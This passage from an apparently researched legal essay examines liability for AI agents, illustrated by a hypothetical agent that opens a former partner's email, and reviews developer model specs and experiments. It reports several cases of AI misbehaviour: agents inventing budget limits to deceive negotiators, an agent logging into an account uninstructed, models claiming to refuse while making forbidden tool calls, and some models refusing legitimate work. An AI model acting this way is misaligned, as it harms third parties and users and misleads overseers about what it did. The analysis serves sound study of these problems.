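- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard it is to explain what the system did
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable its users were

A system might meet this test for a tort claim and fail it for a criminal charge.

Two experiments tested whether agents behave in ways that courts associate with intent. In the first, an agent had to build a server with a log-in system in an environment that kept failing because of missing software, wrong file permissions and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences. All the negotiations ended in agreement, and the agents made up budget limits and cost constraints,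 although they were not instructed to mislead anyone.

The negotiation experiment seems more relevant to liability. Persistence is weak evidence of intent, since a chess program also keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. Nor does persistence show that anyone wanted an illegal step along the way. The invented budget limits show that an agent may deceive people in an ordinary commercial task without being asked to. A company that knows this and still lets the agent negotiate will find it harder to argue that the next false statement was an accident.

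Gervais and Nay look for a guilty mind in the company. They would look for recklessness in its decision to release an agent into a dangerous setting, even if nobody foresaw the precise harm. The Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company could not protect itself by refusing to run tests, because courts may treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

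But it is unclear what makes a risk "substantial" for a product that performs millions of tasks. If an agent breaks into an account once in ten million tasks, the risk in any one task is tiny, yet the company can be almost certain that the agent will eventually break into someone's account. Wilful blindness does not resolve this either, because under the Code it requires awareness that the relevant fact is highly probable, and a company that has never tested its agent may not have that awareness.

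Gervais and Nay also answer the objection that attributing intent to a system effectively makes it a legal person. They argue that attribution applies to one legal question at a time, gives the system no rights and leaves responsibility with humans. This is a good answer for civil law, but it leaves the original gap in criminal law, because a court that attributes the log-in to the company must still find guilt in somebody. Some courts combine what a corporation's employees knew, but in Dana's case no employee knew anything. Gervais and Nay refuse to find guilt in the machine and accept that civil or administrative penalties will often be more appropriate.

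### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would place legal duties on the agent itself. They call it a "legal actor", something that can act in the eyes of the law and has duties, whether or not it has rights. The law already separates rights from duties, since a small child has many rights and few duties. They argue that an agent can read a law and change what it does in response. We do not blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would have to make sure that their agents complied, which is the basis of the paper's design rule.

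O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for what an agent knew or intended. The law could treat an agent as "knowing" whatever information is in its input. The agent's instructions would help show what it intended, as would the reasoning that many models write out before they act, although this text does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Techniques for studying a model's internal workings may eventually help too. If the agent's records in Dana's case included a note that the account belonged to the former partner, a court could find that the agent knew whose email it was opening.

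A court can do nothing to an agent that breaks its duty. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, adds that only humans respond to the incentives that law creates. An agent may also have no human officeholder behind it whom the law can find, question and replace. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have always acted through such people.

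This objection would be decisive if nobody else had to answer for the agent. But O'Keefe and colleagues want humans to remain accountable, so the agent's duty serves mainly as a standard for judging what happened. A court could find the log-in wrongful before deciding who should pay. Still, a legislature could get much the same result by making the company liable directly. The case for putting duties on agents is therefore strongest where the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent. O'Keefe and colleagues stress government work because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from claims.

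### If a person had done it

Another approach is to ask whether a person who did what the system did would have broken the law. Florida's attorney general made this comparison when he said that a human in ChatGPT's place would face a murder charge. O'Keefe and colleagues list several bills that use a similar test. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "critical harm" to include certain conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human committed it. Bills introduced in New York and Illinois in 2025 used similar wording. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties. This liability would apply if "an adult human of sound mind" who did the same thing would have met the elements of negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.

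The test overcomes the argument that a machine cannot commit a crime, but it does not specify what the imaginary person was thinking. Someone who opens another person's email with a password found in an old file may be spying, or may honestly believe that the account belongs to the firm. A court would need a further rule about knowledge, such as the one O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for information in the agent's input. Negligence is easier to judge, because the court can ask what a careful person would have done.

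The comparison also tends to be easier for acts than for advice. Entering someone else's account is normally wrongful, so the imaginary person would have to explain why it was not. But only the speaker's knowledge or purpose could make it wrongful to describe how account recovery works, which is normally innocent.

### Why speech usually requires fault

The Constitution treats acts and words differently on intent. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and she came to fear for her safety. A Colorado court convicted him under a test that asked whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the state also had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the messages would come across as threats of violence.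 Ayres and Balkin slightly overstate the rule when they say he must have understood that he was putting someone in fear.

Justice Kagan was concerned about people who keep quiet, even though their speech would be lawful, because they are unsure where the line is or worry that a court will make a mistake. Requiring a guilty state of mind protects them, but it also lets some real threats go unpunished.

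Defamation law also usually makes liability for speech depend on fault. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which lawyers call actual malice. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person must still prove some fault, usually negligence, at least when the statement concerns a public matter. The Constitution sets no such minimum for most physical acts. A careless driver has to pay for the injury, and the keeper of a tiger may have to pay even without being careless.

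Ayres and Balkin think AI does not need the protection speakers receive, because a program has no liberty to preserve and cannot be frightened into silence. But its developer can be frightened into restricting it, and users would then lose lawful answers, much as readers would have lost lawful books in *Smith v. California*. Ayres and Balkin reply that protecting listeners does not require a different standard, since the law does not excuse a deliberate liar just because people wanted to hear the lie. That is true, but it shows only that listeners get no more protection than the fault requirement gives them. They could still lose a great deal without it.

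The disagreement is narrower in practice than it sounds, because Ayres and Balkin propose negligence, not strict liability, for a chatbot's false statements. The First Amendment already allows a negligence standard when private people sue. For public figures, however, Ayres and Balkin would replace actual malice with reasonable care, which may be unconstitutional if courts decide that a chatbot's answers are speech.

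### Strict rules for acts, fault-based rules for advice

This asymmetry may be where the line between speech and conduct is most clearly useful for AI. A legislature could make a company strictly liable, in civil law, when its agent enters an account, moves money or deletes data without authority, but liable for advice only if somebody was at fault. In the case of the log-in that Dana did not request, the partner would have to prove that the agent entered the account without permission and caused harm, but not that anyone intended it. If the assistant had only explained how account recovery works, the partner would have to show that the company was careless or knew of a plan, depending on the standard of fault.

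The best practical argument for this division is that a company can check an act more easily than it can check what people will do with advice. An agent can check the user's authority before logging in, although some honest users would then have to prove who they are or type in a password themselves. But the company can't control how people use an explanation once it is on the screen, so the only sure way to avoid liability is to explain less to everybody.

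Stricter rules for acts would burden some users more than others. A blind customer who relies on an agent to use a badly designed website would lose far more from a refusal than Dana would. Companies would also have a reason to present acts as advice, for example by having the agent write a log-in script and asking the user to press a key. Courts would need to treat this as execution, and the court's doubts in *Corley* about a "momentary" human step suggest that they could.

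"Fault" also covers very different standards. Doctors and lawyers are already liable to their clients for negligent advice, while the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to readers who relied on it. An assistant seems closer to the professional when it advises one user about a particular illness or lawsuit, and closer to the publisher when it explains a subject in general terms. In the second case, a negligence rule would let juries decide, after something has gone wrong, what the assistant should have left out. For advice that helps someone else commit a crime, knowledge or purpose seems a safer minimum, given the reasoning in *Rice*.

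### When the act is a message

Strict liability should apply when the harm does not depend on what a message means to its readers. Logging in to the partner's account invades privacy whatever the agent writes while doing it. A tool call alone cannot be the test, because some agents act by publishing. The coding agent used a tool to post its attack on the software maintainer, but the injury came from what people read. Making its operator pay for any false statement, regardless of fault, would conflict with *Gertz*.

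In many cases the victim could still prove fault. An operator who lets an agent blog about real people and never reads the posts is arguably negligent, which would be enough for a private person's claim. A public figure would have a much harder time, because recklessness under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) requires serious doubts about whether a statement is true, and an operator who has not read the post may have none. Ayres and Balkin would partly solve this problem by finding actual malice when a user asks for defamatory material, true or not, about a public figure. Existing law could probably accommodate that, since the request shows indifference to the truth. Their proposal would not help when the agent started the attack without a request.

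*Counterman* creates the same difficulty for threats. Suppose Dana tells an agent to do whatever it takes to get the partner to reply, and the agent sends a message threatening violence that Dana neither wrote nor approved. A prosecutor would probably have to prove that Dana consciously ignored a substantial risk of such a message. That would be difficult the first time, but much easier if Dana had seen an earlier threat from the agent and left the instruction in place.

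### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want a liability rule for AI actions that nobody intended. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but not compensation for injured people. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of 4 December, the proposal had not become law.

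Such a rule would help the former partner, but two of its words need careful definition. If "unintended" means that the developer did not intend the act, the developer would have to pay even when Dana orders the break-in. If it means that nobody intended the act, the developer would pay only when the agent goes further than Dana wanted. "Actions" could include a model's answers as well as its tool calls. The Act would then make developers liable for a model's words even when they were not at fault, and they would have a serious First Amendment objection if courts treat the answers as speech.

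Other proposals differ in how much an injured person would have to prove. A Senate draft would set a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its duty of care is close to Ayres and Balkin's standard. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and leave existing negligence and product claims in place. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

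Under a duty of care, the partner would have to show what the company did wrong, which may be nearly impossible if nobody can explain why the agent used the password. Strict liability would remove that burden. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance or a shared compensation fund to make sure victims are paid.

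## Turning the doctrines into rules for refusal

Judges developed these doctrines to decide who should pay damages or go to prison after someone had been harmed. An assistant that receives Dana's request has to decide whether to help before any harm occurs, usually within seconds and after hearing only one side. But the doctrines depend on facts that an assistant can often check or at least ask about, such as who performs an act and what a helper knows.

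The procedure below arranges the facts as five questions. No court or statute requires it, and a company that followed it could still lose a lawsuit. It is stricter than the law in places, because a court needs proof of a guilty mind to convict someone of aiding a break-in, while an assistant can refuse a request that merely appears to seek such help.

### Five questions and five responses

The assistant can answer fully, answer in general terms, ask the user something, require confirmation before it acts, or refuse. Its choice depends on these questions:

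1. *Is the underlying act unlawful?* The underlying act is what the user wants to bring about, such as opening an account. If it is lawful, the assistant can normally help in any degree. If it is plainly a crime or a serious civil wrong, the assistant should offer general information at most. If the answer depends on a missing fact, such as who owns the account, the assistant should ask or check before it gives specific help.
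2. *Who would perform it?* If the user would, the assistant can explain a good deal without knowing who the user is. If the assistant would, it needs some evidence that the user has the right to have it done.
3. *What does the assistant know about this user's purpose and authority?* A stated criminal plan rules out help that a stranger could have had. Evidence of authority can make even a log-in acceptable.
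4. *How specific is the help?* A general explanation is useful to everyone with a similar question. A plan for a named target is useful to one person, so that person's reasons matter more.
5. *Can the effect be undone?* If a mistake is easy to reverse, the assistant can act and report what it did. Otherwise it should get confirmation first.

When someone asks for an explanation, the assistant should assume an innocent purpose unless the conversation suggests otherwise. Most people who ask about account recovery, for example, have locked themselves out. But if the assistant is asked to do something that requires authorization, it should assume there is none until it has some evidence. A bank clerk similarly explains transfers to anyone who walks in but asks for identification before moving money.

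An assistant should ask the user a question only if the answer could change what it does. It can usefully ask "Whose account is this?" but not "Will you use this responsibly?", because everyone will say yes to the second. Dana could still lie about the account. The deceived assistant would then be in the position of Saunders's wife with the apple, and most of the blame would be Dana's, but the partner would still be harmed. For the log-in, the assistant should therefore look for evidence beyond what Dana types, such as the firm's administrator records.

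Reversibility draws less on the doctrines than the other questions do, because someone who steals money is still guilty of theft after returning it. The nearest legal equivalent is the preliminary injunction, which courts grant partly because money cannot repair some injuries. The idea is more familiar in engineering. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool calls that may be impossible to reverse, and instructs the assistant to take extra care with them. Breaches of privacy belong in the same group, because an intruder still knows what was in an account after logging out.

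Asking the user to confirm an action is useful when the user has the right to decide but may have overlooked a consequence. If the user doesn't have that right, confirming the action doesn't give it to them.

### The verdicts for Dana

In the first version below, Dana has told the assistant that the account belongs to the former partner and that the partner doesn't know about the plan. In the lawful version, Dana's firm owns the account and Dana has authority to open it.

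| Degree of help | The partner's account | The lawful twin |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | **Answer in general terms.** The assistant can explain what the law forbids and how people obtain business records lawfully. It leaves out ways around the provider's checks, because Dana has announced what they would be for. | **Answer.** The act is lawful, and the same explanation helps anyone who has lost a password. |
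| Tailor | **Refuse** the plan. It would have little use except the intrusion, and the assistant knows the target and the purpose. It can offer a plan for asking the partner or a lawyer for the records. | **Answer.** The plan goes through the firm's email provider, which will check Dana's authority itself. |
| Prepare | **Refuse** the message in which Dana poses as someone else. It is ready to use and deceptive. An honest letter to the partner is fine. | **Answer.** The draft is in Dana's own name and makes only true claims. |
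| Execute | **Refuse.** The assistant would commit the intrusion itself, nobody with authority has agreed, and Dana cannot unread the emails. | **Check authority, then require confirmation.** The administrator records can show Dana's right to the account. Dana should approve the request and any password change, which might lock out colleagues. |

If Dana had asked how account recovery works without mentioning the partner, the assistant should have answered in full. That answer would still have been right if Dana revealed the plan ten minutes later, but the assistant should take the plan into account from then on. It should also be somewhat suspicious of a convenient change of story. If Dana is refused and then says that the firm owns the account, the assistant should ask for better evidence than Dana's word before it does anything specific.

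The procedure goes furthest beyond the law in requiring a refusal to write the plan, because under *Taamneh* the company would probably not be liable for the plan unless somebody there knew about Dana. But the refusal doesn't deprive Dana of anything Dana had a right to.

Suppose Dana says that the partner is in hospital and has asked for help with urgent invoices. This may well be true, in which case a flat refusal would hurt both of them. The assistant can sensibly move down one degree by drafting a message that asks the partner to grant Dana access through the provider's own settings, or by helping Dana prepare a request to the provider. The partner or the provider can then agree if the story is true, and has a chance to stop the intrusion if it is false.

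The same idea explains why, in the lawful twin, a recovery request is safer than logging in with an old password the agent found in a file. The provider checks the request before it opens the account. Using the password would bypass that check, so if the agent had misread the firm's records, nobody would notice until it was in the account.

### The rules that developers publish

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, draws two distinctions that a criminal lawyer would recognise. It treats harm that the model causes directly as generally worse than harm that the model facilitates but another person freely chooses to cause. It also treats harm from something the model did on its own initiative as generally worse than harm from something a user or business told it to do.

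The constitution illustrates both with human examples. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later commits a burglary. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. Both locksmiths and both advisers may still have done something wrong.

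The locksmith comparison is sound, but its two cases differ in several ways at once. Unlike the burglar-locksmith, the teacher doesn't enter the house, and presumably knows nothing about the student's plans and teaches a general skill. If the student had described the plan and asked for a private lesson on the victim's own front door, the teacher would look much more like an accomplice. The comparison also omits the most common case, in which a locksmith opens a door for an owner who has lost the keys. This is execution rather than advice, but it is innocent if the locksmith has some reason to believe the customer lives there.

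A client's instruction excuses much of what a financial adviser does with the client's own money, because people may take risks with what they own. It excuses much less when somebody else bears the loss. Dana's instruction to log in therefore doesn't weaken the partner's complaint against the assistant, although it makes Dana responsible as well. When the agent logged in without Dana's request, using an old password it had come across, its action was both direct and uninstructed, so it falls on the worse side of both of the constitution's distinctions.

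These distinctions carry weight, but other considerations can outweigh them. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution moves from rigid rules to reasoning from principles but keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on help with biological weapons. Anthropic, on its web page *Claude’s Constitution*, calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and acknowledges that its models might not always live up to it.

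OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a code of rules. It ranks instructions by authority, with root rules first, then instructions from OpenAI's system messages, from developers and from users, and guidelines last. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. In the 2025 version, the model was to default to inaction if two root rules conflicted, which resembles the law's reluctance to treat an omission as aiding and abetting.

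The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. One reason for the update, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Minimising harm is one of the Spec's five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does.

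OpenAI has long considered the user's purpose in deciding whether its models should help with illegal acts. In examples from *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the model should not list shoplifting methods for someone who wants to shoplift, but should describe common methods to a shop owner who wants to watch for them. The company accepted that a thief could misuse the second answer, and called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". OpenAI went further in the 2025 Spec, telling the assistant to withhold even ordinarily available information once a user's intent appeared illicit.

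The shop owner is a lawful twin like Dana's, and nobody checks whether the shop exists. Taking the user's word seems right for shoplifting, because the methods are well known and each theft is small, but it would be reckless if the user said they ran a virus laboratory.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes a training method for requests whose purpose is unclear, such as a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking could be planning a Fourth of July celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely could, and reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals. "Answer in general terms" has the same aim. It works well for explanations, which can be more or less detailed, but not for an agent's actions, such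 as logging in to an account, which can't be made less detailed in the same way.

The rules for agents changed in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found several changes that matter here:

- The instruction to control and communicate side effects moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.
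- The description of what root rules are for puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking applicable laws.
- The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.
- The model should check with users who might regret a request on reflection, such as one to send an angry email.
- The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

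Mowshowitz regrets the change to side effects, though he reports that Anthropic's model Opus thought it made no practical difference. The change is defensible if the side effects fall on the user, since people may decide that they don't mind an agent cluttering their own files. But they should not be able to waive the interests of a former partner, which the root-level concern with privacy and law has to protect.

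Under a speech-conduct test alone, an agent forbidden to log in to the partner's account could write instructions for a second agent, or hire a person to answer the security questions, and describe its own part as mere speech. The rule on delegation prevents this. The rule on simulations helps with the email tool that sends nothing, because a model cannot reliably tell from the text of a call whether it reaches a working mail server.

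Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not help a model with difficult cases. Dana's request is a weak test for the same reason. Nearly any rule would require a model to refuse to break into the partner's account, so the hospital story is more informative.

OpenAI also has rules for its users. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, state that they are "no substitute for legal requirements" or professional duties, and that users who break them may lose access. OpenAI could therefore cut off Dana's access without a court ever deciding whether the plan was a crime.

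### Refusing illegal acts by design

Developers already tell their models to obey the law, at least to some extent. The root-level instructions in the 2025 Spec, for example, require models to avoid behaviour that could break laws. O'Keefe and colleagues would make this a legal requirement for agents in high-stakes settings, especially government. They would build agents with a strong motivation to follow the law in general, instead of programming a short list of prohibitions. Current models can already reason about legal texts with some reliability and search for statutes and cases, whereas older scholarship assumed that engineers would have to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers on hard questions.

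O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that serves the user. A henchman may look law-abiding for long periods. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. A henchman might refuse Dana's request if the partner's provider kept good records, and agree if it did not. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when nobody is likely to find out. O'Keefe and colleagues think deployers in government and some other settings should have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

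The first difficulty is deciding which laws an agent should refuse to break. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a hypothetical founder who leaves a team of agents to do market research, design a prototype and prepare a pitch for investors. Scraping websites might breach their terms of service, the prototype might infringe a patent, and the optimistic financial forecasts might be fraudulent. These are very different kinds of wrong. An agent should refuse to write a fraudulent forecast, but it would be of little use if it stopped at every disputed term of service.

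O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, rather than asking for perfect obedience to every law, though they are unsure exactly where to stop. Recent statutes use a much shorter list. Kolt notes that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to the risk that a model will do things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. That list omits unauthorised access to an email account, which would be on any reasonable list of central criminal prohibitions.

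For unclear laws, O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk, including by doing something it thinks may be illegal. *Amazon v. Perplexity* shows why this is necessary, since two courts disagreed within five months about whether the shopping assistant was probably breaking the law. An agent that avoided every legal doubt would have spent those months refusing to make purchases its customers wanted. The amount of risk an agent may take should depend on what happens if it is wrong, so it should have more latitude to make a purchase, which can usually be refunded, than to enter someone's private messages, which cannot be undone.

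Unjust laws are a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by a company, which is a good reason not to let a developer decide which laws deserve obedience. But elected legislatures have passed terrible laws. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped an enslaved person escape could go to prison for up to six months, so an agent that strictly followed the law would have refused to book that person's passage north.

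Limiting the rule to central laws doesn't solve this, because a law against helping fugitives was a criminal prohibition and Congress considered it very important. A better reply is that a duty to refuse illegal acts does not create a duty to perform every legal one, so the agent could also refuse to help a slave-catcher, however lawful the request. The distinction between explaining and executing helps a little more, since the agent could still tell people what the law says, why others think it is wrong and how lawyers might challenge it, but the escapee would still not have a ticket. A developer who wants agents to make exceptions has to trust them to recognise injustice, and that freedom would also let them break good laws by mistake.

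### Where a pure speech-conduct rule fails

A rule that let the assistant say anything the First Amendment protects, and required care only with tool calls, would be much simpler than the five questions but sometimes too permissive. If somebody asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, a correct answer is only text, and somebody else would have to do the laboratory work. But the answer could still contribute to a vast number of deaths, and the company cannot take it back once the user has read it.

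Both companies reject the simple rule for such cases. Anthropic bans help with biological weapons, and the "red-line" principles in OpenAI's Spec, unchanged in the October update, state that its models should never facilitate the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. An assistant may therefore refuse even an honest virologist with an excellent reason for asking. This means it should consider severity before the five questions. If a mistake could contribute to mass casualties, the assistant should refuse specific help, even to users who seem innocent and even if it would only be explaining.

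This exception hinders legitimate research, so it should stay narrow. Volokh's worry that courts will stretch such a category applies equally to a company's policies. Explaining how vaccines work or why some diseases spread faster than others is not giving weapons instructions. How specific the help is still matters, but the user's assurances count for much less than in Dana's case.

A pure speech-conduct rule would also be too strict about harmless acts, because it would treat a calendar entry and a train booking as conduct, along with the intrusion into the partner's email. If the agent asked for approval each time, users would soon approve everything without reading it, and the approval screen would stop protecting them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. An agent can do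 this only if it saves its questions for decisions that matter.

Legality alone would not identify those decisions. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. The user owns the files and nobody has committed a crime. The agent should still have asked first, because the instruction was ambiguous and the deletion may be permanent.

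Users with lawful reasons would suffer most if a company applied the rule by looking for suspicious phrases, because they might use some of the same words as Dana. A widow may need to get into her late husband's email to find an insurance policy. A woman who has left a violent partner may want to know how he could still be reading her messages, and the answer will resemble instructions for reading someone else's. A security tester may have a contract to attack the account named in the request.

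These users fare better under the five questions, though not perfectly. The tester can produce a contract. The woman who has left her partner needs an explanation and help with her own account, so she shouldn't have to prove anything. The widow is harder to help because she may have no document that an agent can check. The assistant can still find the provider's procedure for the accounts of people who have died, help her fill in the form and leave the provider to check the death certificate. This takes longer than having the agent try her husband's old passwords, and the delay doesn't protect anyone in her case.

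### One policy for millions of people

Unlike a locksmith, who decides about one customer at a time, an AI company decides how its model will answer everyone who asks a given question. In 2025, OpenAI was already describing systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's constitution therefore suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best across all of them. Under this approach, some requests are too dangerous to grant even if only one sender in a million would cause harm, while others are fine to grant even if most senders have bad intentions.

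A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the share of users who intend harm, *u* the extra chance that the assistant's help makes one of them succeed, *H* the harm from each success, and *B* the benefit to each honest user. Helping everyone does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *u* × *H*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand people who ask how account recovery works wants to break into someone's account, and that the explanation raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point. The company should then stop explaining only if an intrusion is at least about 100,000 times as bad as leaving one honest user without an answer.

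Suppose the same people ask an agent to log in for them, and it does so without any checks. The agent does all the work, so *u* could be close to 1. The company should stop if an intrusion is more than about 1,000 times as bad as leaving an honest user locked out, and a serious intrusion may well be. A check that reduced the share of wrongdoers to one in 100,000 would bring the threshold back to about 100,000. Much of the moral difference between explaining and executing therefore comes from how much the help contributes, and checking users' authority can make up for a larger contribution.

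For the virus question, suppose that only one asker in a million is a would-be attacker and that the answer again adds one percentage point. If each honest asker saves an afternoon, the answer saves about 100 million afternoons for every attack it makes possible. That is roughly 600 human lifetimes, so an attack that killed several thousand people would outweigh the benefits. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and for rare disasters the estimate of *p* is little more than a guess, so the calculation is more useful for seeing which facts matter than for deciding whether to answer.

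It also treats users as if each asked only once and independently of the others. After a refusal, Dana can start a new conversation and try a different story, or split the plan into questions that each look innocent, as the hackers who used Claude did. A human adviser would probably remember the first attempt. If one wording gets past a model's refusal, Dana can post it online and thousands of strangers can use it the same day. A rule that accepts a well-told story will therefore fail more often over time than it did in testing.

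Mistaken refusals spread in the same way. If a locksmith wrongly turns away the widow, she can walk to the next shop, where someone with different judgement may believe her. An assistant with a mistaken policy turns away every widow in her position, and the next app they try may run on the same model.

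## How models treat the same request as a question and as a task

In most experiments, models refused a harmful request in chat but carried out the same request, or a close variant, once they had tools. If doing something deserves more caution than explaining it, models should refuse to act at least as often as they refuse to answer. Some newer models may have a different problem, in that they almost never perform a forbidden act but also refuse much of the work that users are entitled to.

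### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark, separately scored how often agents refused harmful tasks and how often they completed them. If a model refused in half of its runs and completed the task in half, those could be different runs, or the model could have refused in words and done the task anyway in the same runs. Cartagena and Teixeira set out to count the runs in which a model did both.

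In February 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Each model played an assistant in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field it had four or five simulated tools. It received seven requests for data it should not touch, five of them worded to get past its safeguards, and two legitimate requests as controls. The researchers ran every request under three system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One was neutral, one told the model to check authorisation before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools. This produced 17,420 usable runs.

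A program compared each tool call with rules defining the forbidden actions, such as opening patient records. An attempt counted even if other software blocked it. A separate check looked for a refusal in the model's final message. The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs on the legitimate requests.

Every model sometimes refused in words and made a forbidden call in the same run. Even when the system prompt included an instruction to check authorisation, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of those with forbidden requests. Almost half of these cases came from the legal field.

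The share is much higher among runs in which the model refused. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The figure was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. With the safety prompt, the figure ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

Much of Claude's lead comes from not using tools at all. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. When the models did use tools, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

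The order of events complicates these results because the researchers scored the last message, which came after all the tool calls. An agent that opened a patient's file and then declined to repeat its contents would count as refusing while acting. If Dana's agent entered the former partner's inbox and then declined to summarise the emails, the refusal would spare the partner some harm, but the agent would already have intruded. Other runs are harder to excuse, such as those in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user while putting the real social security number into a tool call.

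### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira always supplied tools, so their experiment cannot show whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts came in matched sets of three: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Half the sets were harmful and half harmless.

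Twenty rules defined unsafe calls, such as those that requested protected health data or left the approval number field empty. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the chat answers were refusals. The table shows the results for harmful requests.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
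| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted what it did with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. Most of the gap was present even without pressure.

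However, the main measure counts requests that a model refused in chat and then acted on, but not requests that it answered in chat and then left undone. Mistral failed to refuse 56% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 35%. Gemma and Command R also did better with tools on this rough count, and only Qwen and Llama did worse. The comparison overstates the harm in chat, since some of the answers were probably harmless, and makes models that rarely use tools look safer than they are. Command R called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. So the experiment shows clearly that refusals in chat often fail to carry over to tool use, but not that every model is more dangerous with tools.

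In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, changing only the instructions and tools around them. All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in plain chat. The refusal rate fell by 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B, the most consistent model, and by 84.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to about 10%.

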